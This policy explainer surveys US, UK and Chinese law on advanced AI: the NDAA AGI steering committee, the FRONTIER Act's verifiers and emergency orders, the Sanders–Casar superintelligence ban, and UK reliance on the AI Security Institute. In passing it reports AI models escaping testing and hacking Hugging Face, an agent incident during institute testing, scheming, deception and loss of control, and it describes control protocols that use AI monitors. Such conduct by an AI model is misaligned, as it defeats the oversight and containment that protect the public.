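One federal statute uses the term "artificial general intelligence". Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) mentions AGI four times but does not define it. Senator Mike Rounds's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604*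 (2025), would have named it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

The committee has two chairs, the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the military's second-highest officer, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Its other members include senior officers from each branch of the armed forces. It must meet at least once every three months. Its tasks are to:

- write a policy for how the department will evaluate, adopt and govern systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI;
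- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from frontier models to brain-inspired computing, and what infrastructure they would need;
- assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI, and plan defences against their use of it;
- study how advanced AI would affect military commanders;
- develop a strategy for adopting such AI with safeguards, including ways for people to override it.

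The strategy must keep "appropriate human decision making" only "to the extent practical", which leaves the department a good deal of discretion. The committee's findings are due to Congress by 31 January 2027. The department must publish the unclassified part but may put the rest in a classified annex. The section expires on 31 December 2027.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes related sections that require a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, as well as isolated computing environments for experimenting with them. According to Lawfare, the act also requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states.

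Section 1535 applies to the Defense Department, so a private company could build AGI without owing any duty under it. The missing definition of AGI therefore matters less than it would in a law that regulated developers. The committee can study systems that may or may not qualify as AGI, and nobody faces a penalty if it misclassifies one.

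## How would the bills before the US Congress define and regulate advanced AI?

None of the bills described here is law, but they show what American legislators might do about AGI. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its two-year term ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The FRONTIER Act would regulate the largest models much as the states do, but with licensed inspectors and a federal power to stop work on a model. Two other bills define superintelligence, and one of them would make building it a crime.

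### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. The bill does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It defines a frontier model as the state laws do, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It then sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates:

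| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency report on each new model, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, yearly audit, registration, reports on internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

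A company must meet both figures to enter a higher tier, and it keeps the duties of the tiers below. The spending test would cover some labs that fall below the states' revenue threshold. A lab that earned $200 million over three years and spent $3 billion on AI would be a large developer under the bill, even though its annual revenue could not have reached California's $500 million threshold. As in the states, a lab with no product would not have to have a framework.

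Most of the duties for the first two tiers come from the state laws, but the bill makes some of them stricter. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which California leaves to developers. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, including the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face, although the bill does not define "loss of control". The bill also adds cyber weapons to the weapons a model might help people make, so the definition of catastrophic risk would no longer exclude attacks by a hacker who closely directed the model.

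The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, the same as California's, but each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that published its framework a month late could owe about $30 million.

### What the licensed verifiers would do

Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire an *independent verification organization* to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough, which no state requires.

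The Under Secretary would license these verifiers after finding that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are adequate. The process would then run as follows:

1. The verifier gets access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. Its assessment covers internal use as well as released models.
2. At least every six months, it sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, listing any weaknesses and recommending corrections.
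3. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or will do.
4. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether this is enough.
5. The developer sends the opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

If a model's abilities change between reports and an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier must report this within seven days. If the verifier finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

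The verifier cannot block a release, and the bill itself does not clearly require the developer to make the recommended corrections. The Under Secretary's regulations could specify when corrective action is mandatory. Without such a rule, a company could receive an unfavourable opinion, file it on time and proceed, unless the Secretary intervened.

The standard that verifiers must apply is also rather permissive. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a verifier estimated a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, the expected loss would be $10 billion, and on a simple reading, a model with $20 billion in expected benefits would pass. This test is awkward for AGI because its developers expect enormous benefits, and a large enough estimate could justify almost any risk. The bill does not explain how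 to value lives or whose benefits count.

Verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over disasters involving models they had assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity should make it easier to find organisations willing to verify models, but it weakens one of their reasons to do so carefully. The main incentive for care would be the risk of losing their licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if a verified model turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning.

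### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if they found that it presents an *imminent catastrophic risk*. The bill defines such a risk as one that is "present or impending". The power would therefore clearly cover models still in testing, whereas the EU's powers over such models are in dispute.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement and lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, but the Secretary could skip this step if there were no time. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified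 versions of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs, so the developer could not avoid the order by distilling the model into a new one.

A developer could ask the department for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Until a final order followed, the developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could therefore shut down a product for six weeks before any judge considered the evidence. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

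The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, emphasises that this procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The text expressly includes the president. The provision looks like a response to complaints about informal pressure on AI companies, and it would give developers a published process and a right of appeal, which they now lack. But it limits only actions taken at least in substantial part because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that wanted to impose export controls, as the Commerce Department did on Anthropic's models in June, could cite ordinary national security reasons and argue that the limit did not apply.

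### Thresholds that officials could raise but not lower

The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but the bill gives no power to lower them.

This seems at odds with the bill's instructions. The Under Secretary must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let a developer get the same abilities from less compute. If training became four times as efficient, a model that once needed 2 × 10^26 operations would need only 5 × 10^25, which is half the threshold. The model would be just as dangerous as before, but the law would no longer cover it, and only Congress could bring it back in.

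The restriction is defensible because a power to lower the threshold would let an official impose duties, backed by large fines, on companies that Congress had not meant to regulate. The EU accepted that risk but gave its Parliament and Council a veto. A similar veto for Congress would address most of the objection to such a power.

### What would happen to the state laws

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still apply general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own AI purchases.

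The bill's wording is open to some dispute. A state could claim that obligations already in force are not "new", although the bill also bars states from enforcing such laws. California's whistleblower protections do not clearly fall within any of the three areas and might remain in force, which matters because the bill has none of its own. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers under the federal law, so the states would keep part of their enforcement role.

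The bill might also leave the public with no enforceable framework from any developer, under state or federal law, for up to a year. The preemption clause has no starting date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors, and verification would start even later. Congress could easily avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

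### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing advanced AI and give it 90 days to set up the testing programme.

The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to CongressDocket, a site that summarises legislation, the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but it would need Congress's approval. The programme would collect data on the likelihood of *adverse AI incidents*. These include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, a significant erosion of civil liberties, and "scheming behavior", which usually means that a model hides its real aims from the people in charge of it. Attempts at any of these also count as incidents.

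The bill would prohibit anyone from deploying a covered system for use in commerce without complying with its obligations for developers. The U.S. Senate text sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation, whereas the FRONTIER Act and the state laws set maximum fines. Because the prohibition applies to deployment, it would not directly stop a company from training a dangerous model and keeping it.

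The bill also defines *artificial superintelligence*, and the definition includes operating autonomously over long periods and superhuman cognitive performance. Including autonomy is useful because a system that answers questions very well but cannot pursue a goal for more than a few minutes is less likely to escape control. The prohibition on deployment does not depend on this definition, so officials could enforce it by checking a system's compute, without having to prove in court that the system was superintelligent.

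At least one wider proposal also includes testing at the Energy Department. A summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn describes a programme with the same name and much the same task, alongside rules on social media and chatbots for children.

### How Sanders and Casar define superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence in the United States.

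The bill's definition of the AI it covers changed during drafting. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, covered AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in many fields, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the introduced version requires a system to outperform humans in most domains or tasks. A system that equalled people at everything but surpassed them at little would be AGI by most definitions. The September summary would have covered such a system, but the main definition in the introduced bill apparently would not.

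The bill's second, alternative definition covers a system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Such a system need not be generally intelligent, so an AI that was good only at designing and spreading pathogens might qualify.

Neither definition is easy to apply. "Human performance" could mean that of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field. On the scale by Morris and colleagues, a system that outperforms the average skilled adult is only a little above level 2, while one that outperforms everyone is at level 5. If a court chose the average adult as the standard, a prosecutor could make a serious argument that the leading models of late 2026 are already superintelligent. Under the specialist standard, the company could defend itself by finding enough tasks at which some human still does better.

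### Precursor characteristics, the pause and the penalties

The sponsors do not rely on those definitions alone. The bill also bans systems that show a *superintelligence precursor characteristic*, meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the capacity to:

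- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

A system with even one of the defining traits would be banned. Nobody could develop, fund, deploy or possess it, and the ban would cover use inside a company as well as release. The ban on possession could also apply to someone who had only downloaded an open model.

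The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. That is about where the EU's stricter duties begin, and a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Recruiting enough specialists could take a long time, if the EU AI Office's experience is a guide, and a president or Congress that disliked the technology could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

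After that, a company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before releasing the system to the public. None of the state laws creates a true licensing system like this. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from models and the destruction of any superintelligence.

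People who broke the bans or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer who trained a model knowing that it might have a banned trait could therefore face prosecution, even without intending the model to have it.

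### Whether a ban can take effect before the harm

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, criticises proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. It argues that a law defined by an outcome cannot operate until the outcome has happened, and after extinction nobody would be left to enforce it. It concludes that a useful ban must identify and prohibit the features that make the disaster possible.

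The essay's model is nuclear arms control. Treaties and the inspectors who apply them use measurable quantities, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and the treaties do not simply prohibit "weapons that might end humanity". For AI, the essay suggests looking for thresholds in abilities such as replicating autonomously, acquiring resources at scale or deceiving people systematically. It warns that if nobody looks for these thresholds, legislators will fall back on compute limits that companies' lawyers will find ways around.

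The essay's argument is a little too strong logically. The law often punishes people for having the means to do harm before they do any, as with possessing a bomb, and the Sanders–Casar bill likewise bans the *capability* to disempower humanity. The difficulty is proving that an AI has that capability. A bomb's effects are known from other bombs, but no AI has ever disempowered humanity, and nobody can safely test whether one could. A prosecutor would have to convince a jury that an untested ability exists, while the company's experts disputed it. In practice, the essay's objection therefore still applies, at least to the bill's second definition.

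The precursor characteristics partly answer it. Before release, evaluators can test whether a model helps a novice design a weapon or hacks its way out of a restricted environment. These are the kinds of trait the essay calls for, but the bill sets no threshold as precise as the essay's 8 kg of plutonium. It doesn't specify how much help with a weapon is too much, or how often a model must deceive people before it has the "capacity" to do so, and even an AI that bluffs at poker deceives humans in some sense.

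The phrase "could lead to" also creates uncertainty. If the six traits are only examples, whether another trait is illegal depends on a forecast about superintelligence, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary. American courts can strike down criminal laws that do not give fair notice of what is forbidden, so this wording might not survive a challenge.

The item on AI research depends on what counts as "greatly" accelerating research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's contribution to the research. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that qualifies. A better version might set a number, for example by banning models that an independent evaluator finds make research more than three times as fast. Any such number would be somewhat arbitrary, as is 25 kg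 of uranium, but it would give companies and prosecutors a clearer standard.

### The case against a ban

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw AI that already exists. The sponsors' press release described today's models as able to hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and to automate research into smarter AI, and both abilities are on the list. On this account, the leading developers would be breaking the law from the day the ban took effect, because of what their systems might become rather than any harm they had done.

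This is a strong criticism of the bill as drafted. Unlike the pause, the precursor ban is not limited to models above 10^25 operations, and it does not end when the new department issues its rules. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he has expressed excitement about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, but a lab could lose a model that was useful for medicine because the same model was good at hacking. The sponsors could reply that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, leaving the rest of the model usable. But it is difficult to remove one ability from a model without damaging related ones, and a model that assists biologists well may have to know a lot about pathogens.

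Another objection is that if American companies stop and Chinese ones continue, the United States might lose its lead without preventing superintelligence. President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Sanders told Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union in similar circumstances. The comparison only partly answers the objection, because Reagan did not dismantle American missiles before negotiating, while the bill's pause would begin at once, whether or not China agreed to anything.

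Supporters think the danger justifies the bill's drawbacks. Sanders argues that companies whose leaders admit they are losing control should not be free to make their products more powerful, and Casar says no other industry sets safety rules by its own tolerance for risk. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Anyone who agrees with him has good reason to accept considerable overreach in the law. Others who take the danger seriously want a narrower law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for confronting the problem but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

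Congress could adopt the approval system without the ban. It could require developers to submit plans and obtain permission for their largest models without defining superintelligence, and officials could judge each model on its test results. That would avoid most of the problems of definition, though it would give officials a great deal of discretion.

### What the new Congress means for the bills

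When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Cappelletti reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Control of Congress changes in January 2027, after the November midterm elections. The new majority will choose committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings, so proposals that had little chance of a vote in 2026 may get one.

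The bills will still be hard to pass. President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the 100-member Senate to overcome a filibuster. A permanent ban with prison terms is unlikely to attract enough Republican support. The FRONTIER Act probably has better prospects, since a Republican introduced it and a Democrat has promoted it. However, New York's law and most of Illinois's will take effect two days before the new Congress meets, and Democrats from those states may be reluctant to give them up.

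Casar already seems to be adjusting his approach. In November he called for a ban on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and suggested a "skinny bill" on that subject alone, which he thought some Republicans might support. A narrower bill would avoid the argument over what superintelligence is. But his current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. Because AI already contributes to research at the leading labs, the new bill would have to specify how much of that work people must still do.

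## How does the United Kingdom oversee advanced AI without a dedicated law?

The United Kingdom has no statute on general-purpose or frontier models. Existing regulators apply their own laws to the ways people use AI, and a government research body, the AI Security Institute, tests the most capable models if their developers agree. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the leading developers, but by early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. The government is seeking an international agreement first, while two parliamentary committees want new UK laws as well.

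### How existing regulators cover AI

In 2023 the previous Conservative government published a white paper with principles for regulating how people use AI rather than the technology itself. The principles have no statutory force, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate on autonomous AI. Regulators therefore rely on the laws they already enforce.

Those laws assign responsibility for AI in the same way as for older statistical methods, according to evidence published by the UK Parliament. For example, a council that uses AI to decide who gets housing support has the same duties under data protection, equality and human rights law as one that uses a simple formula. One advantage is that regulators can act without anyone first having to define AI, let alone AGI.

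The disadvantage is that the laws mostly apply once someone puts a system to use, so they fall on users more than on designers. Regulators cannot test a system before release or block it if they consider the risk unacceptable, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). If a developer is still training a model, or uses it only for its own research, it is unclear which regulator would be responsible for the model's safety.

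### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

The government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at its AI Safety Summit, which also led to the International AI Safety Report. In 2025, ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute to emphasise security. Its more than one hundred technical experts test models before and after release for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.

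The Institute also studies how to keep AI under control. One team designs *control protocols*, such as having one AI monitor another and flag suspicious actions for a person to review. Another funds alignment research. In May 2026 the Institute published tests showing that the length of the hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

All of this depends on developers' cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a House of Commons committee, points out that the Institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation leaves three things uncertain:

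- whether the Institute will get access to a new model before release;
- whether a company will disclose an incident;
- whether a company will act if the Institute considers a model more dangerous than the company does.

Companies still let the Institute test their models. In October its scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models after work with leading developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Developers get expert testing in return, and probably some goodwill. These incentives are weakest when a test might delay an important release. In the same announcement, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said companies should "not release the system" if they could not adequately control its risks, but no British law on frontier AI would penalise a company that released it anyway.

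In January 2025 the government said it intended to make the Institute a statutory body, but it has not done so. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026. The Institute's website still lists it as part of that department. A statute would make the Institute harder for ministers to reorganise or close, but Parliament would have to grant it the right to test anyone's model separately.

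In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that one of the summer's incidents with AI agents occurred during the Institute's own testing. The Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. It stopped the work, published an investigation, and is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet use. If Parliament gives the Institute legal powers, the incident is a reason for a separate regulator to supervise its tests.

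### The promised bill since 2024

The House of Lords Library traces the government's plans up to December 2025, and ministers' letters and speeches continue the story:

- **June 2024.** Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech in July, which sets out a government's legislative plans, made a similar commitment.
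- **March 2025.** The minister then responsible, Feryal Clark, said the government was still refining its proposals and would consult the public "in due course".
- **June 2025.** The Guardian reported that ministers had given up a short bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next parliamentary session.
- **December 2025.** The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill".
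- **September 2026.** Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

The bill's intended scope was never clear either. In October 2025, a witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the government had described it as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the law to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. Such a scope would also be awkward to draft, because new models might soon pass a threshold set just above the best current ones.

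The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used this power by October, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026).

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may go further. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. In October ministers said they would explore strengthening the bill and related rules to address loss of control over AI, and look at how to identify and report near misses. But the bill mainly protects services from attack. Unless ministers add duties for model developers, a company could comply with it without telling the government how it tests its models.

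### Ministers' answers on AGI and superintelligence

In the January 2026 written answer on AGI, Narayan named no safety mechanisms, although the question had asked what the government was doing to develop them. He said the Institute's role was to build evidence on the risks so that the government could prepare for them, including the possibility of very rapid progress.

The House of Lords discussed superintelligence on 3 February (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Berger asked when the government expected it to arrive. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger said leading companies had repeatedly broken their safety pledges and asked when ministers would regulate. Leong said they would "legislate where necessary", but carefully, so as not to stifle innovation or make Britain less competitive.

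Leong answered other peers less directly. When Lord Tarassenko suggested a group of experts to investigate progress towards superintelligence, she said the Institute had run more than 30 tests for self-replication and deception in a couple of months. Viscount Colville asked whether Britain might copy California's requirement that developers publish assessments of catastrophic risk. Leong said the government was already doing a lot but had to do more, then talked about AI skills and small businesses.

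By October, the government's language had changed more than its policy. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" but promised to legislate only "wherever necessary", which leaves open what would make a law necessary. Ministers have so far treated AGI and superintelligence as subjects for research and emergency planning, and have not proposed a legal definition of either.

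### What parliamentary bodies found

The House of Lords Library's briefing, which makes no recommendations, describes two ways people might lose control of AI. Loss of control is *passive* if people stop supervising a system properly because it is too fast or complex, because they trust it too much, or because competitors have automated the same work. It is *active* if the system undermines human control, whether by design or because its goals differ from those its developers intended. British law does not currently require developers to guard against either.

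The briefing also summarises advice from outside groups. In a July 2025 report commissioned by the government, the research organisation RAND recommended a shared definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. RAND also suggested that governments consider mandatory reporting. The campaign group ControlAI wants a ban on developing superintelligence.

The committee that called for an AI bill in September 2026 was the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. It finds that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, which are often less able to find or prevent the problem. Its main recommendations are that Parliament should:

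- ban the uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, after a public consultation on which these are;
- require prior approval for other systems with a high risk of violating rights;
- make everyone in the supply chain, including developers, carry out checks suited to their role and to the risk;
- set up a single independent regulator with the power to punish wrongdoing.

This would be a broad law, closer to the EU's AI Act than to California's SB 53. The committee describes foundation models in almost the same words the AI Act uses to define a general-purpose model, and a highly capable general system would probably meet that description. But the committee's tests for a ban or prior approval depend on the threat to human rights, so they suit a discriminatory recruitment tool better than a model that escapes during testing.

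The business committee's November report deals more directly with frontier AI. It followed evidence in October from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns, and then from current representatives of four AI companies. The committee identified ten gaps in British law. Eight of them correspond to issues that the EU or American states have already faced:

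| Gap in the UK | Nearest rule in the EU or US states |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | California defines catastrophic risk but lets developers decide how much to accept |
| Power to gain access to models | The EU's AI Office can demand access |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but only of compliance |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments |
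| Safety evidence before release | California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by release |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory in the EU and California |
| Power to restrict or stop a model | The EU can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Whistleblower protection | California protects staff who work on critical safety risks |

The remaining gaps are in safeguards for open models, whose release nobody can reverse, and in ways for injured people to get compensation. The committee recommends measures for all ten gaps and thinks Britain may also need a general duty on developers to prevent harm. It wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how old and new laws would work together.

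### The Manchester Compact and the case for international principles first

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute's directors had warned him in a letter the day before that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

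Burnham's main response was to propose a *Manchester Compact*, an international agreement that Britain hopes to reach during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four proposed guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
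3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered companies independent testing by the Institute. His statement contained no bill to regulate frontier developers.

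The government works internationally mainly because companies develop and deploy these systems across borders, so no country can deal with the risks alone. Narayan adds that openly distributed models make it impossible for Britain to isolate itself. A British law could not, for example, stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model that anyone can download. The business committee notes that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, both G20 members.

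Narayan also argues that a country needs expert institutions as well as laws. In his October speech, he said that Britain's early laws against child labour achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four factory inspectors. The comparison also supports the government's critics, because the 1833 Act gave those inspectors a legal right to enter factories, while the Institute needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

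### Objections to waiting

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Britain to pursue international agreements and legislate at the same time. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said new protections could not wait until the risks had become reality. The government had two months to respond to the committee's report. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments, and that the campaign group and others have written to Burnham to object.

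The business committee also sees international cooperation as only part of the answer and wants domestic measures in the short and medium term. Parliament had already begun to question the voluntary approach after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. The chair of the science committee wrote to Narayan to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what incidents companies had to report (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

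Britain also may not need to wait for an international agreement before it legislates. The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that supply models in the EU, and Britain could apply similar rules to companies that supply models in Britain. Because the British market is smaller, a company might release its models there late or not at all, and strict rules could make developers less willing to help the Institute. But a modest law requiring incident reports and access for testing would probably not drive many companies away, since the leading developers already have to report serious incidents elsewhere.

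Britain would probably need such a law even with a compact. G20 agreements do not normally bind companies, so Britain would have to legislate to guarantee that developers report incidents and let independent experts check their work. If Burnham is right that the tipping point may be near, preparing that legislation during the negotiations would save time. It might also help him persuade other governments, because Britain could show them a working version of the rules it was asking them to accept.

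## What do China, South Korea and Japan require of advanced AI?

China, South Korea and Japan have no separate legal category for AGI, although China's official safety guidance discusses self-improving AI and loss of control in some detail. China regulates services that generate content for the public, most of which need official clearance before launch. South Korea sets safety requirements for systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. Japan's AI law consists mostly of instructions to the government and contains no fines.

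### China's rules for public AI services

China's main binding rules on advanced AI are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them jointly with six other departments.

The Measures cover technology that generates content such as text, images, audio or video when a company uses it to provide a service to the public in mainland China. A company that offers its model to others through a programming interface also counts as a provider. The model's size and ability make no difference, so even a small chatbot with a public website is covered. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, however powerful their models are.

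Zou and Zhang, who study law and communication, explain that the Measures focus on the safety and security of information content. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their services from generating illegal content, such as calls to overthrow the state. They must use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property, protect what users type in and try to stop children from becoming dependent on the service. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities.

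Providers that break these rules face penalties under older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also have foreign services that do not comply blocked.

### How a service gets cleared

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this broadly enough to include most general chatbots. The Measures call the procedure a filing, but for large models it works much like a licence:

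1. The provider assesses its own service, or hires someone to do so, and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office. The documents include its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
2. The provincial office examines the documents and tests the service.
3. The national CAC reviews the case and adds successful services to a public list.

A company that builds an app on a model already on the list goes through a simpler registration.

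China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the tests in a 2024 document. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Reviewers draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and may refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer.

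These figures are unusually precise, whereas the EU's Code of Practice and the American state laws leave developers to decide what counts as passing a test. However, China's figures apply to what a model says to users. The 2024 document advises providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but sets no test for any of these.

### Models that the service rules do not reach

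The Measures apply to public services, so a Chinese company can train a very capable model and use it for its own research without going through the filing process. They would not have covered the testing in which OpenAI's models escaped and hacked Hugging Face, even if it had taken place in China. The hacking could still have broken other laws. The Measures also do not cover services offered only to foreigners abroad.

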